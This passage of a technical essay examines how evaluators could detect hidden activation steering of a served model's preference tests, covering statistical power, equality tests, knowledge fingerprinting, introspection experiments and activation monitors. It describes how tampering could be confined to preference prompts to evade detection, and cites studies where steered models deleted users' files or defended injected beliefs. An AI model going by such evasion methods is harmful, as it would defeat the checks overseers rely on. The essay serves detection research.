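Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several consistent rankings and switch between them from answer to answer. They estimated that the effective number of rankings each model used on the car dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. A host that steered only some requests would also create a mixture, with one ranking for the steered answers and another for the rest. An evaluator who found two rankings in Gemma 4 where there had been one would have reason to investigate, but a second ranking would not be unusual in most of the other models.

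Tampering is harder to hide when evaluators compare the model's choices with its ratings and behaviour. If the steering runs only during pairwise choices, a model might pick message-sorting 95% of the time, yet rate it 3 out of 10 when asked about it alone, or quit halfway through. To avoid such mismatches, the tamperer would have to steer the task's words in every format, by amounts that give consistent results.

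There is little evidence on whether a tamperer could make all the answer formats agree. In the choice test by Gilg and colleagues, Gemma went on to do the task it had picked, so its behaviour matched its choice to that extent. Their evidence on ratings comes from open-ended steering, which pushed the answers off the scale, and an evaluator would notice that. Stronger steering also damages the text. When the team steered every token, an AI judge found at most 4% of replies incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, but 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. A tamperer therefore couldn't simply steer more strongly until all the formats agreed. But the evaluator would again need to know how much the formats disagree without steering.

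### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the evaluator does know how the untampered model behaves: it picks a certain task exactly 50% of the time. Steering raises this to 55%. The number of comparisons needed to detect the change is about

n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the known rate and p₁ is the steered rate. The factor 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power, the chance of flagging a real change, at 80%. If p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the evaluator needs about 780 comparisons.

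Usually the evaluator has to estimate the untampered rate too, which adds a second source of error. The test then takes about 1,560 comparisons with the served model and another 1,560 with the reference. Detecting a smaller shift, from 50% to 51%, takes nearly 20,000 comparisons even when the untampered rate is known.

The same push is also harder to detect when the model already has a strong preference. Moving from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 11/9. The same change in odds moves a 90% preference only to 91.7%, which takes about 2,400 comparisons to detect instead of 780. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on pairs of options the model is nearly indifferent between, although a tamperer who wanted to stay hidden would avoid those pairs.

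These figures also assume that the evaluator knows which task to check. An evaluator who must test all 500 tasks needs a stricter threshold for each test to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The standard correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, raises the requirement from 1,560 to roughly 4,500 comparisons per task in each sample. Each task in Anthropic's 50-round tournament had only around 50 comparisons, assuming one opponent per round. With two samples of that size, the evaluator could reliably detect a shift from 50% only if it reached about 77%.

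Using token probabilities avoids most of this work, but the evaluator then has to consider rounding, small numerical differences between machines, and whether the host reports the probabilities honestly.

### Comparing the served model with a trusted copy

This problem is a case of two-sample testing, in which statisticians test whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to language models that companies host for others. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the served model and a trusted copy, and collects several replies from each. If no copy is available, as with Claude, the evaluator can instead use earlier replies from the same service, provided nobody was tampering then.

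The test needs a measure of how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which both replies have the same token. They then calculated

D = (average similarity within the reference replies) + (average similarity within the served replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both sets of replies come from the same distribution, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the evaluator can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate D after each shuffle. If the original D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the evaluator counts the two sets as different.

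For a pairwise choice with a one-letter answer, the test only compares choice rates. If the reference picks A with probability p and the served model picks it with probability q, then D = 2(p − q)². A shift from 50% to 55% gives D = 0.005, while one from 1% to 99% gives 1.92. For a single pair, then, the test doesn't reduce the sample sizes given above. It is more useful for long replies, where a change can show in many places at once.

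Gao and colleagues had models continue passages from Wikipedia. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with compressed weights or a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. It was much weaker against the mildest compression. The team also applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11.

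Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, worried that a dishonest host could recognise an evaluator who keeps repeating the same prompts. Their test sends each prompt to the served model only once. It needs a local copy of the model that can supply token probabilities, and it works as follows:

1. Collect 100 ordinary user prompts. For each, get one reply from the served model and 100 from the trusted copy.
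2. Score every reply by how unusual it is for the trusted copy. At each token, the copy ranks the whole vocabulary by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply. A reply made only of the likeliest tokens scores zero.
3. Find where the served reply falls among the 100 reference replies. If it scores higher than 30 of them, its position is 0.30. Break ties at random.
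4. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the two models are the same.

For the last step, the researchers put the positions in order, r₁ to rₙ, and calculated the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With five prompts and positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the sum is zero and ω² is about 0.017. If the positions are 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, ω² is about 1.04. Values above roughly 0.46 occur by chance 5% of the time.

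Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.86 and 0.90 for hidden instructions meant to break a model's safety training, between 0.39 and 0.64 for weights compressed to 4 bits, and at most 0.13 for 8-bit weights. The test usually did better than Gao and colleagues' test on the changes that either could detect.

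This test may be poorly suited to preferences, because it measures how unusual an answer is and ignores which task the answer favours. Suppose steering raises a task's score by 0.2. The model now picks that task over a weaker alternative 77% of the time instead of 73%, so its answers become more typical. It picks the task over a stronger alternative 31% of the time instead of 27%, so those answers become less typical. If the evaluator uses equal numbers of both pairs, the two effects almost cancel. Evaluators could keep the single-query design but replace the test's score with a count of how often the task wins, which would show the shift in both kinds of pair.

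### Fingerprinting a model by what it knows

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, introduce a newer method that identifies models by their right and wrong answers about obscure facts. They designed it to detect when companies that resell access to other developers' models secretly substitute a cheaper one. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. The method therefore uses questions between these extremes, which one model keeps answering the same way, right or wrong, while others answer differently.

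The evaluator asks the reference model to produce such facts, each with a numerical answer, and keeps those the model repeats when the settings change. The evaluator then questions the reference model again to measure how often its answers mismatch its earlier ones, and sets p₀ as a cautious upper limit on that rate. If the suspect model gives k mismatches in n answers, the evaluator calculates the probability that a model with mismatch rate p₀ would give at least k. A probability below 5% counts as evidence of a different model.

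The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made financial sense for a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. On six real platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 services. The highest mismatch rate was 47.9%, for a service advertised as Claude Opus 4.6, which disagreed with its own earlier answers only 4.3% of the time. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

Fang and colleagues wanted their method to ignore harmless differences in how companies set up a model, such as instructions to act as a customer-support agent. It raised no false alarms in 30 tests with different set-ups, while the test by Gao and colleagues raised 29. But this main strength is a weakness for detecting preference tampering, because an evaluator of preferences needs to know about hidden instructions. The method would also miss a host that steered the model only on preference questions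 and left its memory for obscure numbers unchanged. And because the method treats the official service as the reference, it can't catch a developer that tampers with its own service.

### Tampering limited to preference questions

None of these three studies tested activation steering. They tested other changes, including compressed weights, further training, hidden instructions and substituted models. Steering applied to every prompt would probably alter enough text to give Gao's and Zhu's tests some chance of detecting it, but nobody has measured how strong the steering would have to be.

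An equality test can miss steering that runs only on preference questions, because it compares the served model with the trusted copy only on the prompts that the evaluator sends. If those prompts are Wikipedia passages and the steering code doesn't run on them, the two models' replies come from the same distribution. The test then flags the served model only at its false positive rate, usually 5%, however many replies to those prompts the evaluator collects.

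Retraining is much harder to confine in this way because changed weights take part in every computation, while steering code can check the prompt and do nothing. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and tested it on unrelated Wikipedia passages. After only 42 training steps, their test had more than 50% power to detect the change. Zhu and colleagues define the problem so that the chance of altering a reply can depend on the prompt, but their simulated hosts altered a fixed share of requests regardless of the prompt. They also haven't tested their method against a host that knows how it works.

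The evaluator's best option is to run the comparison on the preference questions themselves. These are easy to recognise in their usual form. The template used by Mazeika and colleagues presents "Option A" and "Option B" and asks for a reply of only "A" or "B", which a few lines of code could detect. An evaluator could instead put the choice inside an ordinary request, for example by asking for help with two chores and saying that the model may start with either. To cover such requests, the tamperer would have to steer a wider range of prompts, including some from ordinary users, and general equality tests could then detect the steering.

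### Detecting a difference and finding its cause

Even if a comparison turns up a difference, the evaluator can't tell from the answers whether someone edited the model while it was running or changed its weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof of this.

Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives to each possible next token w after some prompt. Let Q(w) be any other set of probabilities that a tamperer wants, as long as Q gives no weight to tokens that P rules out completely. The tamperer adds

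s(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w))

to the score of each token before the software turns scores into probabilities. (A token that should never appear gets a score of minus infinity.) Adding s(w) to a score multiplies the token's probability by exp(s(w)), so the result is

P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w)

These already sum to one, so the edited system produces exactly Q. If a second model's weights produce Q without any edit, the two systems give the same probabilities, so no test that uses only their outputs can tell them apart.

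If a model picks tasks A and B equally often, adding 0.095 to the score of "A" and subtracting 0.105 from the score of "B" makes it pick A 55% of the time and B 45%. Training the model to pick A 55% of the time gives the same answers and the same token probabilities, so an evaluator can't use either to tell steering from training.

Camargo's proof covers edits to the final scores, while activation steering edits an earlier layer. The same argument applies whenever an unedited model could produce the same outputs as the steered system. If the steering applies at every token, such a model is easy to construct by adding αv to the constant term of the layer's output, which makes the steering permanent. Steering only the words of certain options would be harder to reproduce exactly in a model's weights, but training could come close enough that no realistic number of questions would reveal the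 difference.

If the host claims to run particular weights with particular settings, and its answers differ reliably from those of a trusted copy with the same weights and settings, then something in the claim is wrong, though the error may be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues tried the test by Gao and colleagues on one commercial service, it found a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, and once the researchers put it back, the detection rate fell to about 21%.

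The pattern of differences can still rule out some causes. Compressed weights or a missing space would affect all sorts of prompts, and there is no reason to expect either to favour one task. If the served model matches the copy on everything except preference questions, and its answers to those shift towards the same task whatever the order, label or wording, an accident is unlikely. But the host could have produced that pattern by steering, by adding hidden instructions to those questions, or by sending them to a different model.

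## Whether the model itself notices

An evaluator could ask the model whether anyone has interfered with it. This needs only text answers and might succeed where comparing choices fails, because the edit passes through the same activations that produce the reply. Researchers have tested this with concept injection, adding a vector for a known concept to a model's activations and checking whether the model reports it. Some models sometimes do, but where the sizes can be compared, these edits were much larger than the one that controlled Gemma's choices. In the experiment most like tampering with a preference, the models reported almost nothing.

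### The original test

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations at the end of a prompt asking about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey injected the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.

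A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning that concept. The last condition matters because a model steered towards "bread" tends to write about bread, and could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, Anthropic's publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials.

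A model's report of whether it notices steering is of limited use to an evaluator. A "no" is weak evidence that nothing was injected, because even the best models missed the injection four times out of five. A "yes" is better evidence, but zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if someone had tampered with one preference test in a hundred, only about 6% of the "yes" answers would come from tampered tests. An evaluator would need many more trials without an injection before relying on a "yes".

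At low steering strengths, the models usually denied that anything had happened. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the replies turned into nonsense. Abstract nouns such as "justice" were the easiest to detect. Random vectors had to be longer than concept vectors before the models reported any, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 in 100.

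The model was also much better at noticing injection when the prompt explained it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept. An evaluator who wants a useful answer therefore has to describe the tampering in the question, which makes the question easy for a tamperer's software to recognise.

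### Injecting only while the model reads

Someone can steer a model while it processes the words of an option, then stop before it answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a model can detect steering that has already stopped. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at layers 21 to 42 of its 64, only while it cached an earlier turn of the conversation, and averaged the results over nine concepts.

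The rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, mentioned earlier, came from a prompt without background information. The team then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how later tokens can draw on earlier internal states through the cache. With both in the prompt, steering raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. In log-odds, the two increases are 0.4 and 4.4, so the added text made the answer about ten times as sensitive to steering. Meaningless filler of the same length had only a minor effect.

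The wording of the question mattered too. The team measured accuracy as the average of two rates, how often the model caught an injection and how often it correctly said there was none, so guessing would score 50%. The model scored 68% without any document when asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. However, a concept left over in the cache could seem salient to a model that didn't know anyone had put it there. The team also falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights instead of editing its activations. It did about as well as with the true description, so its answers couldn't help an evaluator tell steering from retraining.

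The signal was much stronger inside the model than in its answer. The team used a method called the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Under injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 and approached 100% near layer 60, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers. An evaluator who reads only the reply sees the weakened signal. Reading the stronger one requires access to the model's activations as it runs.

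The activations also carried information about which concept had been injected. The team gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order and read its choice at layer 62, before the signal faded. With the most effective of 24 prompts, this method identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

The document didn't help every model. It raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 55% to 88.6% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A question that exposes tampering in one model could therefore mislead an evaluator about another. To find a good question, the evaluator would have to test candidates on a trusted copy of the model with known edits, and only Anthropic could do that for Claude.

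### Asking which position changed

In a pairwise choice, the evaluator would also want to know which option someone altered. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three small models a similar task. The prompt listed ten labelled tokens, and the researchers added a concept vector to one of them or to none. The model had to answer with the altered token's label or "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing.

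The table shows averages over six kinds of label, such as digits in order or letters in shuffled order. Guessing at random among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Named the altered position | Said "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Llama raised a false alarm on 37% of untouched prompts on average, and on 87% when the labels were digits in shuffled order. (Each kind of label had only 30 untouched prompts, so the individual rates are rough.)

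These results also come from favourable conditions. For each model, the researchers picked the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy, then searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the model located most reliably and tested it on 100 of them. A tamperer would instead look for vectors that the model tends to miss. Random vectors would be a simple place to start if they could change a preference. The models located them at most 7% of the time and flagged them no more often than untouched prompts.

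The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads. The first group, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports a change at all. It consists of 32 heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's total. When the researchers copied these heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model often reported a change that wasn't there. Copying in the other direction suppressed correct reports.

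The second group, the router heads, is one or two heads in a later layer that help choose the position. The researchers combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. The model named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's in 3% to 5%. But when they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model mostly answered "none", even when the router heads carried the location. A model can therefore hold information about which option someone altered and still report no change.

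Some concepts were much easier to locate than others, and the size of the disturbance explains little of the difference. In the gate heads, the easier concepts changed the stored keys only 8% to 22% more than the harder ones did, but the heads' queries responded to those changes 20% to 80% more strongly. Whether the model reports an edit therefore depends partly on how strongly these heads respond to the direction of the edit.

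### Training a model to notice

Training can make models much better at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injected vectors, using 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven reported an injection on clean prompts.

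How often the model detected steering depended on the vector's direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made new vectors by other methods, gave them all the same length, and measured how closely each kind matched the training direction. The model detected 91% of vectors from one kind of probe, which had a cosine of 0.86 to the training direction, and 64% of vectors from ridge regression, which had a cosine of 0.70. For three methods with cosines below 0.3, the detection rate was between 1% and 9%.

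Gilg and colleagues also used ridge regression to make their preference vector, but the vector's direction matters more than the method. If a detector was trained on concepts like "London", its training might not have included anything close to the preference direction. An evaluator could add known preference vectors to the training, but a tamperer could then find a different one.

Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. In one test, the researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The trained versions gave the wrong answer between 4 and 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the steered answer. In a preference test, a model might therefore report the steering and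 still pick the steered option, so the evaluator would have to act on the report by discarding the choice.

The training also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%. Training that changes a model this much could easily change its preferences too, and the evaluator would then be testing a different model from the one people use. The host would also have to agree to run the trained version, and a host that was tampering with the test would have a strong reason to refuse.

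### What a "yes" is evidence of

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as introspection. An evaluator can set aside the philosophical part of that dispute, but needs to know what besides introspection could make a model answer yes when asked whether it has been steered.

One view is that models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable replies, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

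The timing of the steering also supports this. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often. Much of the correct naming therefore seems to come from steering during the response. This is fairly encouraging for evaluators, who need to know that someone edited the activations but don't need to know which concept was injected.

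Less encouragingly, steering also made Qwen agree with strange claims. At one of the layers where detection worked well, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked about either of these. At many other layers, though, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

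*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) reports a more specialised mechanism in Gemma-3-27B, the same model whose choices Gilg and colleagues steered. In the model's middle and later layers, the researchers found features (patterns of activity) that produce a default answer of "no", which they call gates. Other features, closer to the injection, respond to many different disturbances and switch the gates off.

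This circuit is missing from the version of the model not trained as an assistant, which reported detecting an injection about 40% of the time whether or not the researchers had injected anything. In another family of models, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. The default "no" also seems to hide much of the model's ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

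Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the usual test can't distinguish "someone edited my activations" from "something here is odd", because both are true on exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with some concept and nobody edited its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the two models that most clearly reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection on these trials. When the models could also choose the prompt as the cause, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

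An alarm that responds to both steering and hidden instructions might be useful to an evaluator, since either could falsify the results of a preference test. But many harmless things are also unusual and could trigger it. For example, a test that asks a model to choose between writing a poem and helping with a fraud might set off the alarm even if no one has steered the model or given it hidden instructions.

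A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, offers a more deflating explanation. It tested 14 open models and found that injection tends to shrink the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", whatever the question. A model that firmly denies detecting a thought becomes less firm after injection, but so does a model that firmly denies that the Earth is flat. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question towards "yes" no more than it moved answers to the factual questions, although individual models differed widely in both directions. The models were also about equally likely to agree that they had detected "oceans" whether the injected concept was "oceans" or something unrelated.

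The post rightly points out that a small change in probability on control questions can hide a large shift in log-odds. If the log-odds gap between "yes" and "no" shrinks from 8 to 6, the probability of "yes" rises only from 0.03% to 0.25%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used questions with obvious answers as a control and report that steering changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, which could still hide a large shift in log-odds.

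Pearson-Vogel replied in a comment on the post that its author had left the steering on while the models answered, which adds noise and makes them more likely to name the concept. In her team's experiment the steering was off by then, and a general drift towards uncertainty wouldn't explain how the activations could indicate the right number in a shuffled list. Lederman and Mahowald also found evidence against the drift. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, and found that injection made "yes" relatively less likely on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", whereas the post would predict the opposite.

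None of this proves that the models monitor their own states. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a concept can persist in the cache without the model recognising it as an intrusion, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit. An evaluator who asks about tampering should therefore also ask unrelated questions on which the model is equally confident that the answer is "no", and check whether those answers shift too.

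### How large the injected vectors were

The preference experiments used much smaller edits than the detection experiments whose edit sizes can be compared with theirs. One way to compare edits is by how far they turn the activation vector. If the added vector is at right angles to the original activation and r times as long, it turns the activation by arctan(r). The table uses this formula for three experiments that measure strength relative to the length of a typical activation. One of them, from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), injected a direction associated with pain.

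| Experiment | Relative length of the edit | Turn | Tokens edited | Layers edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues, preferences | up to 0.06 | up to 3° | All the words of both tasks | One, about a third of the way through |
| Ferrara, pain | 0.3 to 1.5 | 17° to 56° | The whole prompt and reply | One, near the middle |
| Zou and colleagues, ten positions | 3 to 6 | 72° to 81° | One | One of the first four |

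After an edit like those in the last row, the activation at that token points mostly towards the injected concept. The preference edit barely changes the activation. The much smaller edit calculated earlier for moving a preference from 50% to 55% would turn it by only 0.15°.

The other studies give strength as a multiple of their own vectors, whose lengths vary, so their strengths can't be placed on this scale. They still show that detection can drop sharply as strength decreases. In Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained detector caught more than 90% at a strength of 2 but almost nothing below 1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also edited 22 layers at once, while Gilg and colleagues needed only one.

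The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. Zou and colleagues edited a single token, and an attention head that attended equally to 30 tokens would pick up only a thirtieth of that change. If all 30 tokens had the same small edit, the head would pick up the full 0.06. The residual stream also tends to grow from layer to layer, so an edit much larger than the activation at the start may be a modest part of it later.

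Whether a model notices steering could depend more on the vector's direction than its size. Activations already vary along a preference vector from task to task, so later layers may process a steered task just as they would one the model likes. If so, even a model well trained to detect anomalies would miss the steering.

### Asking about a steered choice

No published experiment seems to have applied a preference vector to the words of one option and then asked the model whether anyone had interfered. Ferrara's experiment comes closest, because the injected direction changed what the models chose. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found this direction earlier by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states.

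In one test, Qwen2.5-32B could press a button that deleted the user's files or one that did nothing. It never deleted the files without steering, but did so in 38% of trials when steered with the pain direction. When the alternative was to turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the user's photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under a sadness direction. When asked afterwards what had changed, it never named pain.

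In the main experiment, Ferrara steered every token of a neutral task and the model's answer, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed, offering pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing as choices. The edit remained in the model's record of the earlier turn but was not applied to the question. Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports. Two smaller models did almost as badly. Across three ways of asking and four steering strengths, none of them named pain more than 4 times in 120, and one named it 3 times in 120 when it saw only its own altered text, with no edit in its activations.

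Leaving the steering on during the question didn't help the models notice it. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, they often stopped answering and wrote about being worthless, but they did the same when Ferrara asked them to judge a neutral passage by someone else.

The activations still contained the information, since a probe on them just before the report could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. With training, the models learned to report the state correctly on every new task. But when Ferrara trained them on some directions and tested them on others, they named the new directions at most 6% of the time, much like the detectors that failed on unfamiliar vectors.

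Oddly, an unsteered copy of the model did better than the steered model. At the highest strength, the copy recognised pain in 15% to 79% of the steered answers when it read them as somebody else's writing. Evaluators could try the same thing with a preference test, but a reply of "A" or "B" would give the copy nothing to interpret.

These experiments differ from a preference test because Ferrara steered the whole prompt instead of one option, used an emotional direction, and mostly asked the models to name a state. The edit was at least five times as large, relative to the activations, as the edit that controlled Gemma's choices. If models don't report an edit that large when it changes their behavior, there's little reason to expect them to report a smaller one, although a preference vector might trigger the detection circuit even if a pain vector doesn't.

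Another approach is to ask the model whether it meant to make the choice it made. In choice blindness experiments, psychologists secretly swap the option a person picked, and many people go on to defend the one they rejected. Similar tests on models suggest that some would answer accurately if the tampering were in the text. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) calmly told fifteen models that they had picked something they hadn't, and six caught the error nearly every time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 1.5% of cases when its first answer had included its reasoning, but in 51.7% when it had given only its choice. Models were also easier to fool when their preference was weak.

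They could catch the error because the earlier answer was still in the conversation. After activation steering, the conversation shows the steered option as the model's choice, so there is no mismatch to find. The model might even defend that choice. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's response and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident, but when he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude tended to accept the word as its own. A model steered towards a task while it read the options might likewise insist that it meant to pick that task.

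Reasoning models may even argue for a belief that has been injected into them. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) changed what models with 7 to 32 billion parameters believed the user was currently asking, without changing the prompt or the weights. The models didn't notice, and they confidently misdescribed the request in their written reasoning. An ordinary steering vector didn't reproduce the effect, because a vector strong enough to change the topic pushed the model too far from its normal behaviour.

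The missing experiment would be easy to run on Gemma-3-27B, because researchers have already published methods for steering its choices and for asking it about injections. They could steer one of two tasks, let Gemma choose between them, turn the steering off and ask whether someone had altered the first task, the second or neither. An equal number of unsteered runs would provide a comparison. Macar and colleagues got a detection rate of 10.8% for ordinary concepts. If Gemma noticed preference steering at that rate, 30 steered runs would have only about a 3% chance of producing no reports.

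Even if Gemma did well at noticing steering, an evaluator would still have to trust the host, which could also steer the model's answer about tampering or add a hidden instruction to say that nothing happened.

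## Looking for tampering in the activations

Steering changes a model's activations, so an evaluator who can read the served model's activations can look for the change with a probe or another monitor instead of relying on the model to report it. But activations also vary from prompt to prompt even without steering. A monitor can only detect an edit that stands out from this ordinary variation, and only if it reads the activations that produced the answer.

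### The best detector for a known vector

Suppose the evaluator knows which vector v a tamperer might add, and reads the activation h at one layer and token. Fonseca Rivera and Africa derived the best possible detector for this case. They assume ordinary activations follow a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on the average μ that the evaluator expects for the prompt. Steering with strength α moves the centre to μ + αv and leaves the spread unchanged.

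A covariance matrix, Σ, describes the spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual numbers in the activation, and the other entries show which numbers tend to rise and fall together.

The detector compares how probable the observed activation is with steering and without it. A standard theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, guarantees that no other test with the same false positive rate catches more steered runs. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

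αvᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½α²vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Only the part that contains h changes from run to run, so the evaluator just needs to calculate

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

This subtracts the expected activation and then uses Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, to give less weight to directions that normally vary a lot. Multiplying by vᵀ, which is v written as a row, measures how far the result points along the steering vector. Without steering, s averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Steering raises the average by αvᵀΣ⁻¹v. The signal-to-noise ratio is this rise divided by the standard deviation:

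SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

If the evaluator sets the cutoff to flag 5% of untampered runs, the detector catches 26% of steered runs at a ratio of 1, 64% at a ratio of 2 and 91% at a ratio of 3. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the tamperer is adding or subtracting the vector has to check for both, which lowers the 91% to 85%.

An edit of a given size is harder to detect in a direction where activations already vary a lot. Suppose activations had only two numbers, which vary independently from prompt to prompt, the first typically by 10 and the second by 1. If someone adds 3 to the second number, the ratio is 3 and the detector catches 91% of the edits. If someone adds 3 to the first, the ratio is 0.3 and the detector catches 9%, which is little better than the 5% it would flag with no edit.

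The detector can use correlations to catch an edit even along a direction in which activations vary widely. Suppose two activation values each vary by 10 but nearly always move together, with a correlation of 0.99. The second value then predicts the first to within about 1.4. Adding 3 to the first value alone breaks this pattern, and the detector catches about 68% of such edits.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested the formula only indirectly, through their trained models' reports. The formula correctly predicts that detection rises sharply with steering strength, as they saw in Gemma 2 9B, but their experiment doesn't show how well an outside monitor would detect steering.

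### Why a preference edit may be hard to see

Gemma prefers some tasks to others, so its activations vary along a preference vector even in ordinary use. A steered task might therefore look like one that Gemma likes without steering. This is an inference from the formula, since no published study seems to have run such a detector on a preference vector.

As a rough estimate, if the length of a typical Gemma activation came from equal variation in all 5,376 dimensions, the variation along any one direction would be about 1.4% of that length. The detector would then catch nearly all full-strength edits, which are 6% of the length and would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.4. It would catch about 7% of the much smaller edits that might move a preference from 50% to 55%, which would have a ratio of 0.19.

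Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the preference direction varied three times as much as the average one, the detector would catch only 43% of the full-strength edits and 6% of the small ones. Correlations with other directions could raise these figures, because a task that Gemma prefers without any edit presumably changes the activations in many directions, while the edit changes them in only one. Anyone with Gemma's weights could check this by measuring Σ on a large set of tasks.

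The evaluator can also combine evidence from several tokens, since the edit covers every word of the task. If 30 tokens varied independently, averaging them would multiply the ratio by about 5.5 and raise the detection rate for the small edit from 7% to 27%. The real gain would be smaller, because the activations at all the words of an appealing task probably shift in the same direction. Repeating the prompt doesn't help, because the activations at the task's words are the same each time, apart from small numerical differences.

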